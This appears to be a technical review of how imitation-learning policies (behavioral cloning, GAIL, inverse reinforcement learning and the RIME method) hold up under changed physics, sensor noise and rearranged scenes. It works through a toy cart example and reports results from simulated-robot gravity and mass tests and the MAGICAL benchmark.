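# Robustness of learned imitation policies to changed dynamics, noise and perturbation

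## What imitation methods learn and what can change at test time

Imitation learning is a form of machine learning in which an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert. The expert may be a human driver, an operator steering a robot arm or another computer program. The approach suits tasks where good behavior is easier to demonstrate than to score. In driving, for example, it is easy to record a competent driver but hard to write a convincing formula for how much to penalize a late lane change. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state the agent can be in.

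The recordings come from particular conditions, but the policy then has to work in others, such as when the road is wet, the camera is dirty, or the robot carries a heavier load. Robustness here means how much of the expert's performance the policy keeps after such a change. Comparisons between families of methods are easy to misread because the methods often differ both in how they learn and in how much exposure they had to the new conditions.

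### States, actions and visits

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. It also has dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. In imitation learning, the learner doesn't see the reward and has only the demonstrations.

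Most of the difficulties appear even in a system whose state is a single number. Suppose a cart is at distance x from a mark on its track, and the policy applies a push u. The dynamics are x' = x + b·u, where x' is the next position and b is the strength of the motor. The expert works at b = 1 and pushes u = −0.5x, so x halves at every step. Starting from x = 1, the demonstrations are the state-action pairs (1, −0.5), (0.5, −0.25), (0.25, −0.125) and so on.

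The occupancy measure of a policy is how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair under given dynamics. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), summed over all time steps t,

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. With γ = 0.9, the expert's occupancy measure puts weight 1 on (1, −0.5), 0.9 on (0.5, −0.25), 0.81 on the next pair, and 10 in total. Multiply each weight by the reward of its pair, add up, and the result is the policy's expected discounted reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same under any reward function whatever, which is why matching it is such an attractive target for a learner that cannot see the reward.

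Weights are possible only if the total weight on each state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the weight that flows in from pairs leading to it. These flow constraints depend on the dynamics, so an occupancy measure that is possible at one motor strength may be impossible at another. For a single environment, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that any non-negative weights satisfying the constraints are the occupancy measure of exactly one policy, for which π(a|s) is ρ(s,a) divided by the total weight on s.

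The formula divides zero by zero at any state the policy never visits, which matters a great deal for robustness. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026), which uses a long-run-average version of the measure, writes "arbitrary" for the policy at such states. A cart that always starts at x = 1 and follows the expert never has a negative x, so the rule u = −0.5|x| has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. But if the cart starts at x = −1, this rule gives x' = 1.5x, which moves the cart farther from zero at every step.

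### Copying, matching and inferring a reward

Behavioral cloning (BC) is supervised learning on recorded pairs of states and expert actions. From a chosen class of policies, such as neural networks of a certain size, it picks the one with the smallest average error ℓ(π(s), a) over the recordings, where a is the expert's action. The error may be a squared difference. For policies that output probabilities, it is usually the negative log-probability of the expert's action. Xu, Li and Yu (2020) note in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* that minimizing this error amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions) from expert to learner, averaged over the expert's states. For carts with policies of the form u = −kx, the squared loss is the average of (k − 0.5)²x², so one recorded pair with x ≠ 0 is enough to determine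 that k = 0.5. The cart never moves during training, and the loss does not include the motor strength b.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced, trains by practice. It adds a discriminator D, a classifier that separates the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and alternates these steps:

1. Run the current policy in an environment and record its pairs.
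2. Adjust D toward 1 on the learner's pairs and toward 0 on the expert's.
3. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error toward a higher score), treating log D as a cost to keep low over the whole run.

In symbols, the policy minimizes and the discriminator maximizes

E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π),

where the E terms are discounted averages over the learner's and the expert's pairs, and H(π) measures the randomness of the policy, with weight λ. (Many later papers reverse the labels, so that a high D means "expert".) With the best possible discriminator, the first two terms equal, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. That quantity is zero only when they coincide, at which point D is ½ on every visited pair.

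Suppose the learner pushes its cart by only −0.2x. It visits (1, −0.2), then (0.8, −0.16), and the discriminator classifies both pairs as not the expert's. Because the cost accumulates over the run, the policy update depends on whether a push resembles the expert's and also on where the push leads, which BC ignores. However, Ho and Ermon needed about as much interaction with the simulator as it took to train their experts from the true reward.

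Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that explains the demonstrations, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) define it in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A typical algorithm proposes a reward under which the expert does at least as well as other policies, trains a policy on that reward, compares the result with the demonstrations, and revises the reward. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations. For example, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) note in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* that any policy is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere. Maximum-entropy versions of IRL favor the most random policy that still matches the expert, but more than one reward can still fit demonstrations from a single environment.

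In the cart example, two different rewards make the expert's policy, u = −0.5x, optimal at b = 1. With no discounting, a reward of −(x² + 2u²) per step does this by penalizing distance from the mark and effort. A reward of −(u + 0.5x)² penalizes only deviation from the expert's policy. Because both rewards have the same optimal policy at b = 1, no number of optimal demonstrations there can distinguish them.

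In one fixed environment, IRL and GAIL aim for the same policy. Ho and Ermon proved that unrestricted maximum-entropy IRL, followed by reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, yields a policy with the expert's occupancy measure. GAIL aims to match that occupancy measure without extracting a reward. Its final discriminator is of little use in other environments, because a discriminator that outputs ½ on all the data cannot rank one behavior above another. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) keeps GAIL's training loop but structures the discriminator so that a reusable reward can be extracted from it.

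### What can change

If a policy copies the expert's rule perfectly but the motor changes, the position follows x' = (1 − 0.5b)x. At b = 0.2, x' = 0.9x, and about a third of the original distance remains after ten steps, compared with a thousandth for the expert. At b = 5, x' = −1.5x, so the cart overshoots the mark by more each time and is 58 times as far away after ten steps as it was at the start. For any b between 0 and 4, the rule brings the cart closer to the mark at each step. A change in dynamics can even improve performance. At b = 2, the cart reaches the mark in a single step, which is faster than in the demonstrations.

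Observation noise corrupts the policy's input but does not change the dynamics. Suppose the sensor reads x + n, where n is an independent error at each step with mean zero and variance v. The push becomes −0.5(x + n), and at b = 1 the position follows x' = 0.5x − 0.5n. Since n is independent of x, a position variance of s becomes 0.25s + 0.25v after one step. In the steady state the two are equal, so s = v/3. For other motor strengths, the same calculation gives s = bv/(4 − b), which is 3v at b = 3 and grows without limit as b nears 4. A policy that does well with noise alone and with a stronger motor alone can therefore do badly with both.

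A disturbance acts on the motion directly, like wind or a shove. With a constant extra shift d per step, the cart at b = 1 follows x' = 0.5x + d and comes to rest at 2d instead of at the mark. A larger k in the rule u = −kx reduces this offset, which is d/k, but raises the variance due to sensor noise, which is kv/(2 − k). Going from k = 0.5 to k = 1 halves the offset and triples the noise variance, so even for a cart, "robust" means little without naming the change.

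The starting state can also differ at test time. The expert's rule returns the cart to the mark from any position, but demonstrations that all start at x = 1 don't show what to do on the other side of the mark. The policy u = −0.5|x| fits them perfectly, yet it pushes the cart away from the mark when x is negative.

Embodiment is the agent's body: its shape, joints, sensors and available actions. If the learner's motor cannot push harder than 0.1, it cannot copy the expert's first move, a push of 0.5. The best it can do from x = 1 is reduce x by 0.1 per step for eight steps, then start halving it. If the learner and expert have different numbers of joints, their actions may not correspond in any obvious way.

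### Where the learner may practise

*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three environments. The expert acts in the demonstration environment, the learner practises in the interaction environment, and the experimenter scores the finished policy in the test environment. BC has no interaction environment. Standard GAIL practises in the demonstration environment, and only the test environment differs.

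A method may have one of three kinds of access to the new conditions. It may have to run a frozen policy, with no further training. It may retrain on a learned reward, practising in the new environment with a reward inferred in the old one. Or it may practise in the new environment with the old demonstrations as its guide. On the cart these give very different behavior:

| Access | Weak motor, b = 0.2 | Strong motor, b = 5 |
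|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | u = −0.5x, so x' = 0.9x | u = −0.5x, so x' = −1.5x |
| Retraining on the reward −(x² + 2u²) | u ≈ −0.66x, so x' ≈ 0.87x | u ≈ −0.19x, so x' ≈ 0.07x |
| Practice with the old demonstrations, matching states | u = −2.5x, so x' = 0.5x | u = −0.1x, so x' = 0.5x |

When the motor is weak, the retrained cart returns slowly because this reward penalizes effort. The state-matching cart keeps the expert's pace by pushing five times as hard as the expert did. Which imitation is better depends on what the expert cared about, which cannot be determined from the demonstrations. Retraining is also only as good as the reward. If IRL had returned −(u + 0.5x)² instead, retraining at b = 5 would produce u = −0.5x again, and the cart would diverge while receiving the highest possible reward at every step.

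The bottom row matches only states because, at b = 5, a policy cannot match both the expert's states and its actions except at x = 0. Halving x requires x + 5u = 0.5x, so u = −0.1x, whereas copying the expert's actions requires u = −0.5x. The expert's occupancy measure has weight on the state-action pair (1, −0.5) and on the state 0.5. At b = 5, that pair leads to −1.5, where the measure has no weight, and none of the expert's pairs leads to 0.5. This violates the flow constraints, so no policy has this occupancy measure at b = 5, however long it is trained.

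A learner that still tries to match full state-action pairs has to compromise, and the resulting policy can be strange. The sensible policy u = −0.1x shares no pair with the expert, so a perfect discriminator can separate the two completely and gives it the worst possible score. A policy scores better if it copies the expert's push whenever x is positive and, after each overshoot, jumps back to the expert's next position, visiting 1, −1.5, 0.5, −0.75, 0.25. This policy reproduces all of the expert's pairs, on alternate steps. A real discriminator is a smooth neural network that gives similar scores to nearby pairs, so GAIL would probably not learn this exact policy, but nothing in its objective rules out such behavior.

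Imitation methods differ in what they need for training, whatever the experimenter chooses. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts them by these needs. Offline methods need only the recordings, those in GAIL's family need an environment to practise in, and a third group needs both an environment and an expert who will answer questions about new states. In the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), nearly all the adversarial methods train online, and the BC methods train offline. If GAIL practises at b = 5 and then beats a clone trained only at b = 1, the result mostly measures the value of practising at b = 5.

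### Why exact cloning and exact GAIL agree

To make access as equal as the methods allow, demonstrations and practice both take place at b = 1, and the policies are frozen afterwards. The comparison also assumes unlimited data, a policy class that includes the expert, perfect optimization and no randomness bonus (λ = 0). BC reaches its minimum only when the learner's action probabilities equal the expert's at every state the expert visits. GAIL reaches its minimum only when the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, and the division formula then gives the expert's action probabilities at those same states, so the two learned policies are identical there. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) start from this result in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, writing that "at optimality both methods exactly recover the expert policy". They ask why adversarial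 methods nevertheless did so much better with few demonstrations.

So at b = 5, the exact BC and GAIL policies both push −0.5 at x = 1, and both carts land on x = −1.5. If one policy recovers and the other does not, the difference must come from states outside the demonstrations, practice during training, or finite data, not from GAIL matching occupancy measures while BC does not.

Neither objective constrains the cart's push in states outside the demonstrations. At −1.5, the clone's push depends on how its network happens to extrapolate. GAIL's push depends on both extrapolation and its training history. Early in training, the GAIL cart will have gone past the mark, and the policy updates will have favored pushes that brought it back. The finished policy may retain some of this behavior. That would be a real advantage, but an accidental one, because the final objective gives no weight to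 states that the finished policy never visits.

With finite data, neither BC nor GAIL is exact, and small errors compound. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action is likely to be worse. This mismatch between the training states and the states the policy meets is usually called covariate shift. Xu and colleagues show that if ε is the remaining training error, BC's shortfall from the expert is at most proportional to √ε/(1 − γ)², and GAIL's to √ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the multipliers on √ε are 10,000 and 100. However, ε is a different quantity in each bound. For BC it is the error in actions on the expert's states, and for GAIL it is the error in the whole occupancy measure, which is harder to make small. Xu and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that GAIL is better overall.

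When the environment stays the same, neither BC nor GAIL is consistently better, so GAIL has no general advantage to carry over into changed conditions. On a simulated humanoid, Ho and Ermon found that BC never passed 60% of expert performance while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, but on an arm-reaching task BC needed fewer demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute most of the advantage of adversarial methods to matching the expert's distribution of states. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reran common benchmarks in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* and found that plain BC solves them well when the policy class is broad enough, which suggests the benchmarks were too easy to expose compounding errors. When Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave each method the same tuning budget on four simulated walking robots, BC outscored their version of GAIL on three, by 1,006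 to 13 on the one-legged hopper.

Errors from finite data can also go unnoticed until the dynamics change. In *Stable-BC*, Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024) treat the gap between a cloned policy and its demonstrations as a dynamical system and study whether that gap shrinks or grows. In the cart example, suppose noisy recordings lead a clone to learn k = 0.52 instead of 0.5. At b = 1 the clone's cart follows x' = 0.48x and converges slightly faster than the expert's. At b = 3.9 an exact copy of the expert still converges, with x' = −0.95x, but the clone diverges, with x' ≈ −1.03x.

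## Changing gravity and body mass: a 2022 test on simulated robots

Chae and colleagues tested imitation under changed physics on four standard robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in this research. Hopper is a single leg, Walker2d is a pair of legs, HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, and Ant is a four-legged body. Policies are scored by their return, which is the total reward over an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Most of the reward is for moving forward.

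The test environments set gravity or body mass to between 10% and 230% of its normal value. Halving every mass in a robot has nearly the same effect as doubling the strength of its motors, like going from b = 1 to b = 2 on the cart, because the same torque then produces about twice the acceleration. Lower gravity does not change the response to a torque, but the robot falls more slowly and its joints carry less weight. Neither change makes the task much harder for an expert trained under it. Hopper experts trained at 50%, 100% and 150% gravity earned returns of 3,717, 3,818 and 3,620, so if an imitator's return collapses at one of these values, the changed physics alone does not explain it.

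### Training in one environment

The first experiment used GAIL with a gradient penalty (GAIL+GP). The penalty is an extra term in the discriminator's training that pushes the slope of its output toward 1 at points between the expert's data and the learner's. This discourages abrupt jumps in the output and makes training more stable. The demonstrations and the learner's practice both used normal gravity and mass. Chae and colleagues then froze the policy and tested it at other values of gravity and mass. Its return fell severely as either moved away from the training value.

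How quickly returns decline depends on the robot. Hopper policies trained at 50% or 150% gravity worked only at gravity values very close to the training value, while Ant's returns declined more gradually. Hopper balances on one foot and its episode ends when it falls, so a small timing error can eliminate most of the return. Ant can usually miss a step and keep walking. These results don't show whether GAIL is more or less fragile than BC, because the one-environment test didn't include BC policies.

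### Training in several environments

For the main comparison, Chae and colleagues sampled N settings of the physics and recorded 50 trajectories from an expert specialized to each setting. With N = 2, the samples are 50% and 150% of normal gravity (or mass), and N = 3 adds 100%. With N = 4, both quantities vary, and the samples are the four combinations of 50% and 150%. The policy is a small neural network that has no memory and receives only the current state, not the gravity or mass, so it must use the same mapping from states to actions across the whole range.

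They compared five main methods:

- BC fits one policy to the recordings of all the experts together.
- GAIL-mixture has one discriminator, which separates the learner's pairs from all environments from the pairs of all experts.
- GAIL-single has one discriminator per environment, which compares the learner there with the expert from there.
- OMME (occupancy measure matching in multiple environments) compares the learner in each environment with every expert, and trains against the expert that it matches worst over the whole run.
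- RIME (robust imitation learning with multiple perturbed environments), their own proposal, makes the same comparisons but picks the worst-matched expert separately at each state-action pair.

The table gives the mean and minimum return, rounded to whole numbers, over test environments between 50% and 150%. There are 21 test values when one quantity varies and 36 combinations when both do.

| Robot and change | BC | GAIL-single | GAIL-mixture | OMME | RIME |
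|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, gravity, N = 2 | 1,130 / 649 | 1,616 / 845 | 1,798 / 959 | 2,020 / 1,354 | 2,887 / 2,332 |
| Walker2d, gravity, N = 2 | 971 / 313 | 3,210 / 1,289 | 3,287 / 1,257 | 4,467 / 3,869 | 4,577 / 4,261 |
| HalfCheetah, gravity, N = 2 | 1,300 / −18 | 3,572 / 2,673 | 3,689 / 2,998 | 3,854 / 3,353 | 4,269 / 3,712 |
| Ant, gravity, N = 2 | 2,334 / 1,989 | 3,314 / 2,317 | 3,614 / 2,857 | 3,788 / 2,715 | 4,402 / 3,910 |
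| Hopper, gravity, N = 3 | 799 / 448 | 2,534 / 1,277 | 2,905 / 2,290 | 2,879 / 2,261 | 3,164 / 2,316 |
| Walker2d, gravity, N = 3 | 792 / 595 | 4,104 / 2,343 | 4,550 / 2,544 | 5,107 / 4,485 | 5,197 / 4,821 |
| HalfCheetah, gravity, N = 3 | 1,622 / 510 | 4,513 / 4,033 | 4,746 / 4,298 | 4,693 / 4,517 | 5,013 / 4,599 |
| Ant, gravity, N = 3 | 2,189 / 1,129 | 3,620 / 3,089 | 3,882 / 3,432 | 3,689 / 2,092 | 4,291 / 3,485 |
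| Hopper, mass, N = 3 | 411 / 163 | 1,526 / 1,012 | 3,100 / 2,526 | 3,109 / 2,816 | 3,597 / 3,245 |
| Walker2d, mass, N = 3 | 705 / 354 | 4,663 / 3,668 | 4,824 / 3,605 | 4,495 / 3,783 | 4,753 / 4,199 |
| HalfCheetah, mass, N = 3 | 1,047 / −385 | 4,088 / 2,902 | 4,237 / 3,223 | 4,803 / 4,078 | 5,248 / 4,637 |
| Ant, mass, N = 3 | 4,057 / 3,740 | 4,055 / 3,603 | 4,369 / 4,076 | 4,268 / 4,037 | 4,506 / 4,385 |
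| Hopper, both, N = 4 | 500 / 317 | 1,685 / 840 | 1,636 / 712 | 2,573 / 1,986 | 3,043 / 2,431 |
| Walker2d, both, N = 4 | 330 / 211 | 3,845 / 2,484 | 3,908 / 1,245 | 4,489 / 3,029 | 4,463 / 3,824 |
| HalfCheetah, both, N = 4 | 1,289 / 30 | 3,199 / 2,073 | 3,019 / 1,982 | 3,499 / 2,502 | 3,721 / 2,753 |
| Ant, both, N = 4 | 1,728 / 1,033 | 3,800 / 2,194 | 3,995 / 2,746 | 4,625 / 3,595 | 4,672 / 4,234 |

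On Hopper with varied gravity and N = 2, BC averages 1,129.7 with a minimum of 648.8, GAIL-mixture averages 1,797.9 with a minimum of 959.3, and RIME averages 2,886.7 with a minimum of 2,332.4. RIME has the highest minimum in all sixteen rows and the highest mean in fourteen. The methods often differ more clearly in their minimums than in their means. On Walker2d with N = 2, GAIL-mixture has a respectable mean, but its score at its worst gravity is well under half that mean.

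BC has the lowest mean in every row except Ant with changed mass and N = 3, where it averages 4,057.1 against 4,055.3 for GAIL-single and also has the higher minimum. All five methods do well there, with means between 4,055 and 4,506, while the experts earned between 4,137 and 4,400. Changing Ant's mass within this range is apparently not very disruptive, but changing its gravity is, at least for BC, whose mean drops to 2,189.

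### How RIME works

RIME starts from the goal that the learner's action probabilities should be close to those of the experts in every state the learner visits, in any of the practice environments. Chae and colleagues could not compute this directly, because it requires knowing what each expert would do in the learner's states, and the recordings cover only the experts' own. They first tried to estimate those actions using imitations of the experts, made by BC or GAIL+GP. Even with a single environment this was unstable, because the imitations provided poor guidance in unfamiliar states, and most runs either nearly matched the expert or failed completely.

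The final algorithm uses the recorded pairs instead. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in each of the N environments.
2. For every environment i and every expert j, train a discriminator Dᵢⱼ toward 1 on expert j's pairs and toward 0 on the learner's pairs from environment i. This takes N² discriminators, so 4, 9 or 16.
3. For each pair the learner visited in environment i, compute the cost log(1 − Dᵢⱼ) for every expert and keep the largest, which comes from the expert that the pair resembles least.
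4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to reduce these costs.

OMME differs only in when it takes the maximum:

RIME minimizes Σᵢ Eᵢ[maxⱼ log(1 − Dᵢⱼ(s,a))],

OMME minimizes Σᵢ maxⱼ Eᵢ[log(1 − Dᵢⱼ(s,a))],

where Eᵢ averages over the learner's pairs in environment i. Suppose a policy visits two pairs equally often. The first looks like expert A's work (D is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B) and the second like expert B's (0.1 and 0.9). The average cost is −1.20 for either expert, so OMME assigns −1.20. RIME takes the worse expert at each pair and assigns −0.11. A second policy visits pairs that are moderately plausible for both experts, with D = 0.5 throughout, and costs −0.69 under either rule. Since lower is better, OMME prefers the policy that switches between experts and RIME prefers the one whose every action is tolerable to both. For a robot in the middle of a stride, switching between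 two gaits is probably a good way to fall over.

The comparison of RIME with OMME is the best-controlled in the paper because both use the same demonstrations, practice and discriminators. Moving the maximum inside the expectation raises Hopper's mean from 2,020 to 2,887 when gravity is changed and N = 2. The gain is much smaller in many other rows.

### What breaks when environments are mixed

Chae and colleagues justify RIME partly by arguing that the rationale for occupancy matching no longer holds when a policy is trained in several environments. In a single environment, the flow constraints give one equation for each unknown weight, so a policy has exactly one occupancy measure. With N environments, the averaged constraint has N times as many unknowns but no additional equations. They conclude that one policy might correspond to many mixed occupancy measures, and that matching the mixture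 might not recover the policy.

This argument omits the flow constraints, which still hold separately in each environment and determine its occupancy measure. If the same policy runs in every environment, the mixed weight on (s,a) is π(a|s) times the mixed weight on s, so dividing the first weight by the second recovers the policy, as before.

The difficulty is that the experts follow different policies. Suppose two carts, a weak one with b = 0.5 and a strong one with b = 1.5, each have an expert that halves x at every step. From x = 1, the first expert pushes −1 and the second −⅓, and both carts land on 0.5. The pooled recordings then contain two different pushes for every state. Dividing the pooled weights gives a policy that applies each push at random half the time. Under this policy, the weak cart moves from 1 to either 0.5 or 0.83, and the strong cart moves to either 0.5 or −0.5. The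 experts never visited 0.83 or −0.5, so no policy can match the pooled occupancy measure.

That undoes the agreement between exact BC and exact GAIL. BC can still reach its minimum by reproducing the mixture of pushes or, with a squared error, their average. GAIL-mixture cannot reach a perfect match, so it has to compromise in a way that depends partly on where each push leads in each practice environment. GAIL-single has an even harder target, which requires −1 on one cart and −⅓ on the other from a policy that cannot tell the carts apart. This may be why GAIL-mixture has the higher mean in fourteen of the sixteen rows.

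RIME also depends partly on occupancy measures. To use recorded pairs correctly, it should weight each one by how often the learner visits its state relative to the expert. Chae and colleagues set this weight to 1 because estimating it made almost no difference to the returns. With that simplification, the best possible Dᵢⱼ compares the learner's occupancy measure in environment i with expert j's, as in OMME.

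### Practice and conflicting experts

The gap between BC and the other methods is much harder to interpret. With N = 2, BC had 100,000 recorded steps, with 70% used for training and the rest for deciding when to stop. The adversarial methods had the same recordings plus ten million steps of practice in the environments that bracket the test range.

In one experiment that isolates the effect of practice, Chae and colleagues gave a version of RIME demonstrations from 50%, 100% and 150% but let it practise only at 100%. It did better than GAIL+GP with a single expert, but it still failed when the test physics moved away from the practice environment. So demonstrations from other dynamics were not enough, even with an adversarial objective and the maximum in the right place.

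The results with three environments support the same conclusion. On Hopper with gravity, adding a third environment raises GAIL-mixture's mean return from 1,798 to 2,905, slightly more than the gain from replacing GAIL-mixture with RIME at N = 2. BC receives the third expert's recordings but does not practise in the third environment, and its mean falls from 1,130 to 799. A shortage of demonstrations does not explain BC's low returns. With only five trajectories per expert, RIME averages 2,323 on the same task at N = 2, about twice BC's mean with fifty.

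BC gets worse with more data, which suggests that the experts conflict. Specialists for different gravities may need different torques in the same state, and separately trained experts may also learn different gaits for no physical reason. Averaging is harmless for the two carts, where a push of −⅔ moves the weak cart 0.33x toward the mark and the strong cart all the way to it. But if one expert swings a leg forward where another plants it, the average action may do neither.

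Unfamiliar physics only partly explains BC's poor results on Hopper. When mass varied and N = 3, BC's mean return over 21 tests was 410.7, for a total of about 8,625. At least 18 × 162.7, or 2,929, of that came from the 18 masses without an expert, which leaves at most 5,696 for the three masses with one. The experts earned 11,675 in total at those three masses, so BC got less than half their return under the same physics as its demonstrations.

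A clone of a single expert can score much higher than pooled BC. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) reports that ordinary BC trained on 100 trajectories from one expert scores about 3,340 on Hopper and 4,378 on Walker2d without added noise. The experts and simulator versions differ from those of Chae and colleagues, and the 2025 experiment used the true score to select the best version of each clone, which inflates BC's results. The comparison still suggests that pooling causes part of the loss. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes errors in fitting the actions, averaging of distinct strategies, and drift into new states. Pooled BC can suffer from all three, and the return alone does not show which one made the robot fall.

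The results for Ant with changed mass show that pooling does not always cause failure. Either the three experts act similarly in the states they share, or a blend of their actions still works for Ant. Measuring how much the experts' actions differ in the same states would help decide between these explanations.

### Later tests of gravity, mass and friction

Later work confirms that BC is sensitive to changed physics even without pooled experts. In *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025) cloned one expert per robot from demonstrations under normal physics. They then changed gravity for Hopper and Walker2d, friction in HalfCheetah's joints, and the stiffness, damping or motor range of various joints. BC's returns dropped sharply on all four robots. Hopper could not stay upright even under moderate changes, and Ant lost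 its gait as its joints stiffened or its motors weakened. Ant tolerated changes in mass in the earlier test, but it evidently does not tolerate every change to its body.

BC also did worse overall than two methods designed to withstand changed dynamics. Both train from the same recordings as BC, without practice, so the comparison is fair to BC, but it leaves out GAIL and RIME. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) varied gravity, body mass and joint friction on a simulated walker, but its main comparison includes neither plain BC nor GAIL. *GEM* (2026) tests BC with scaled body masses and frozen policies, but the competing method learns from recorded rewards as well as actions. None of these experiments tests whether BC still ranks below adversarial imitation when both have access to the same environment.

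In *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022) did train BC and GAIL for the same single environment, but they tested noise and irrelevant inputs instead of gravity or mass. They used few demonstrations and kept only every twentieth step of each. Before any perturbation, BC scored 127 on Hopper, against 3,506 for GAIL and 3,570 for the expert. A policy that already fails under normal conditions has little performance left to lose, so readers can learn almost nothing about its robustness from its low scores under perturbation.

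A fair test would start with a BC policy and a GAIL policy that both work well at normal gravity, then freeze them and vary the physics. Even then, return could fall for more than one reason. *When Robots Outweigh Objects* (2026) trains a separate clone for each combination of robot mass and object mass, using 200 expert demonstrations for each. The clones generally succeed more often when the robot is light relative to the object, although they don't fit the expert's actions any more accurately there. When the robot is relatively heavy, the same error in a commanded position gives the object a larger initial acceleration. A frozen clone may therefore do worse at a new mass because its actions no longer suit the physics, or because the new physics makes its ordinary errors more harmful. Comparing the frozen clone with a fresh one trained at each test mass would show how much of the drop comes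 from each cause.

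## Changing starting positions, layouts and physics: the MAGICAL benchmark

The simulated robots in the gravity and mass tests start every episode in nearly the same pose and get most of their reward for moving forward, so a policy can do well in these tests without learning much about what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) designed the tasks in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* so that a person who watched a few demonstrations could infer the goal and reach it in a rearranged scene. They tested whether BC and GAIL could do the same.

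### Eight tasks, each demonstrated in one scene

All the tasks take place in a flat square workspace, where a small robot with a gripper pushes colored blocks around. In the easiest, MoveToRegion, the robot only has to drive into a colored rectangle. In MoveToCorner it pushes one block to the opposite corner. The other six involve several blocks:

- MatchRegions: push every block of the rectangle's color into the rectangle.
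- MakeLine: arrange the blocks in a line.
- FindDupe: find a duplicate of a given block and push it into the same rectangle.
- FixColour: remove the one block whose color differs from that of its rectangle.
- ClusterColour and ClusterShape: sort a jumble of blocks by color or by shape.

The score runs from 0, for doing nothing, to 1, for a perfect demonstrator.

Each task has a demonstration variant, which is a single fixed starting scene. Toyer and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations in it with a keyboard, and each training run used ten of them. GAIL also practised in that scene for a million steps. The policies see the last four camera frames, normally from a viewpoint that moves and turns with the robot. After training, the experimenters froze each policy and scored it on these test variants:

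- Jitter shifts and turns the robot and all objects by up to 5% of the possible range.
- Layout puts the robot and blocks in random positions, and moves and resizes the rectangles.
- Color and Shape reassign the colors or shapes of the objects.
- CountPlus changes the number of blocks, along with their shapes, colors and positions.
- Dynamics slightly changes friction and motor strength, which the policy cannot observe directly.
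- All combines every change that the task allows.

The table gives mean scores over the tasks that have each variant. The last three rows are averages of the per-task scores for Dynamics, CountPlus and All.

| Variant | BC | BC, no augmentation | BC, multi-task | GAIL | GAIL, no augmentation | GAIL, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration scene | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
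| Jitter | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Shape | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Color | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Layout | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Dynamics | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| CountPlus | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| All | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Large changes of position lower scores the most. Layout and CountPlus both move everything and leave BC and GAIL with a small fraction of their original scores. The averages for All are higher only because they include MoveToCorner, where the block always starts near the same corner and BC still scores 0.84.

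The changes in physics hardly affect the scores, but they are deliberately subtle. A policy that reacts to what it sees can correct small errors, just as the cart in the first section reaches its mark with a range of motor strengths. The Dynamics scores therefore don't contradict GAIL's collapse under large changes in gravity.

GAIL was more robust than BC to Jitter but less robust to Color. It started from a higher score and kept 96% of it under Jitter, compared with 88% for BC. Under Color it kept only 38%, compared with 61% for BC. One possible reason for the Color result is that BC trained its policy on randomly recolored images, while GAIL trained only its discriminator on them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GAIL also lost a larger share of its score to Color when neither method used altered images.

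### What the policies learned instead of the goal

Toyer and colleagues concluded that the policies had overfitted to the positions of objects. In FixColour, the robot drove through a similar forward arc wherever it started. In MoveToCorner and FindDupe, it sometimes drove to one side of a block that had moved slightly. These policies had learned a motion that solves the task in one scene, and the ten demonstrations used to train BC and GAIL all came from that scene, so they didn't favour a more general rule. The cart policy u = −0.5|x|, which works on only one side of the mark, has the same problem.

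The policies also relied on color where it was irrelevant. In ClusterShape, where only shape matters, reassigning the colors reduced GAIL's score from 0.44 to 0.02. In ClusterColour, reassigning the shapes barely changed BC's score, from 0.16 to 0.17, but both scores are too low to be good evidence of robustness. When an object had an unfamiliar color, robots often froze or went the wrong way.

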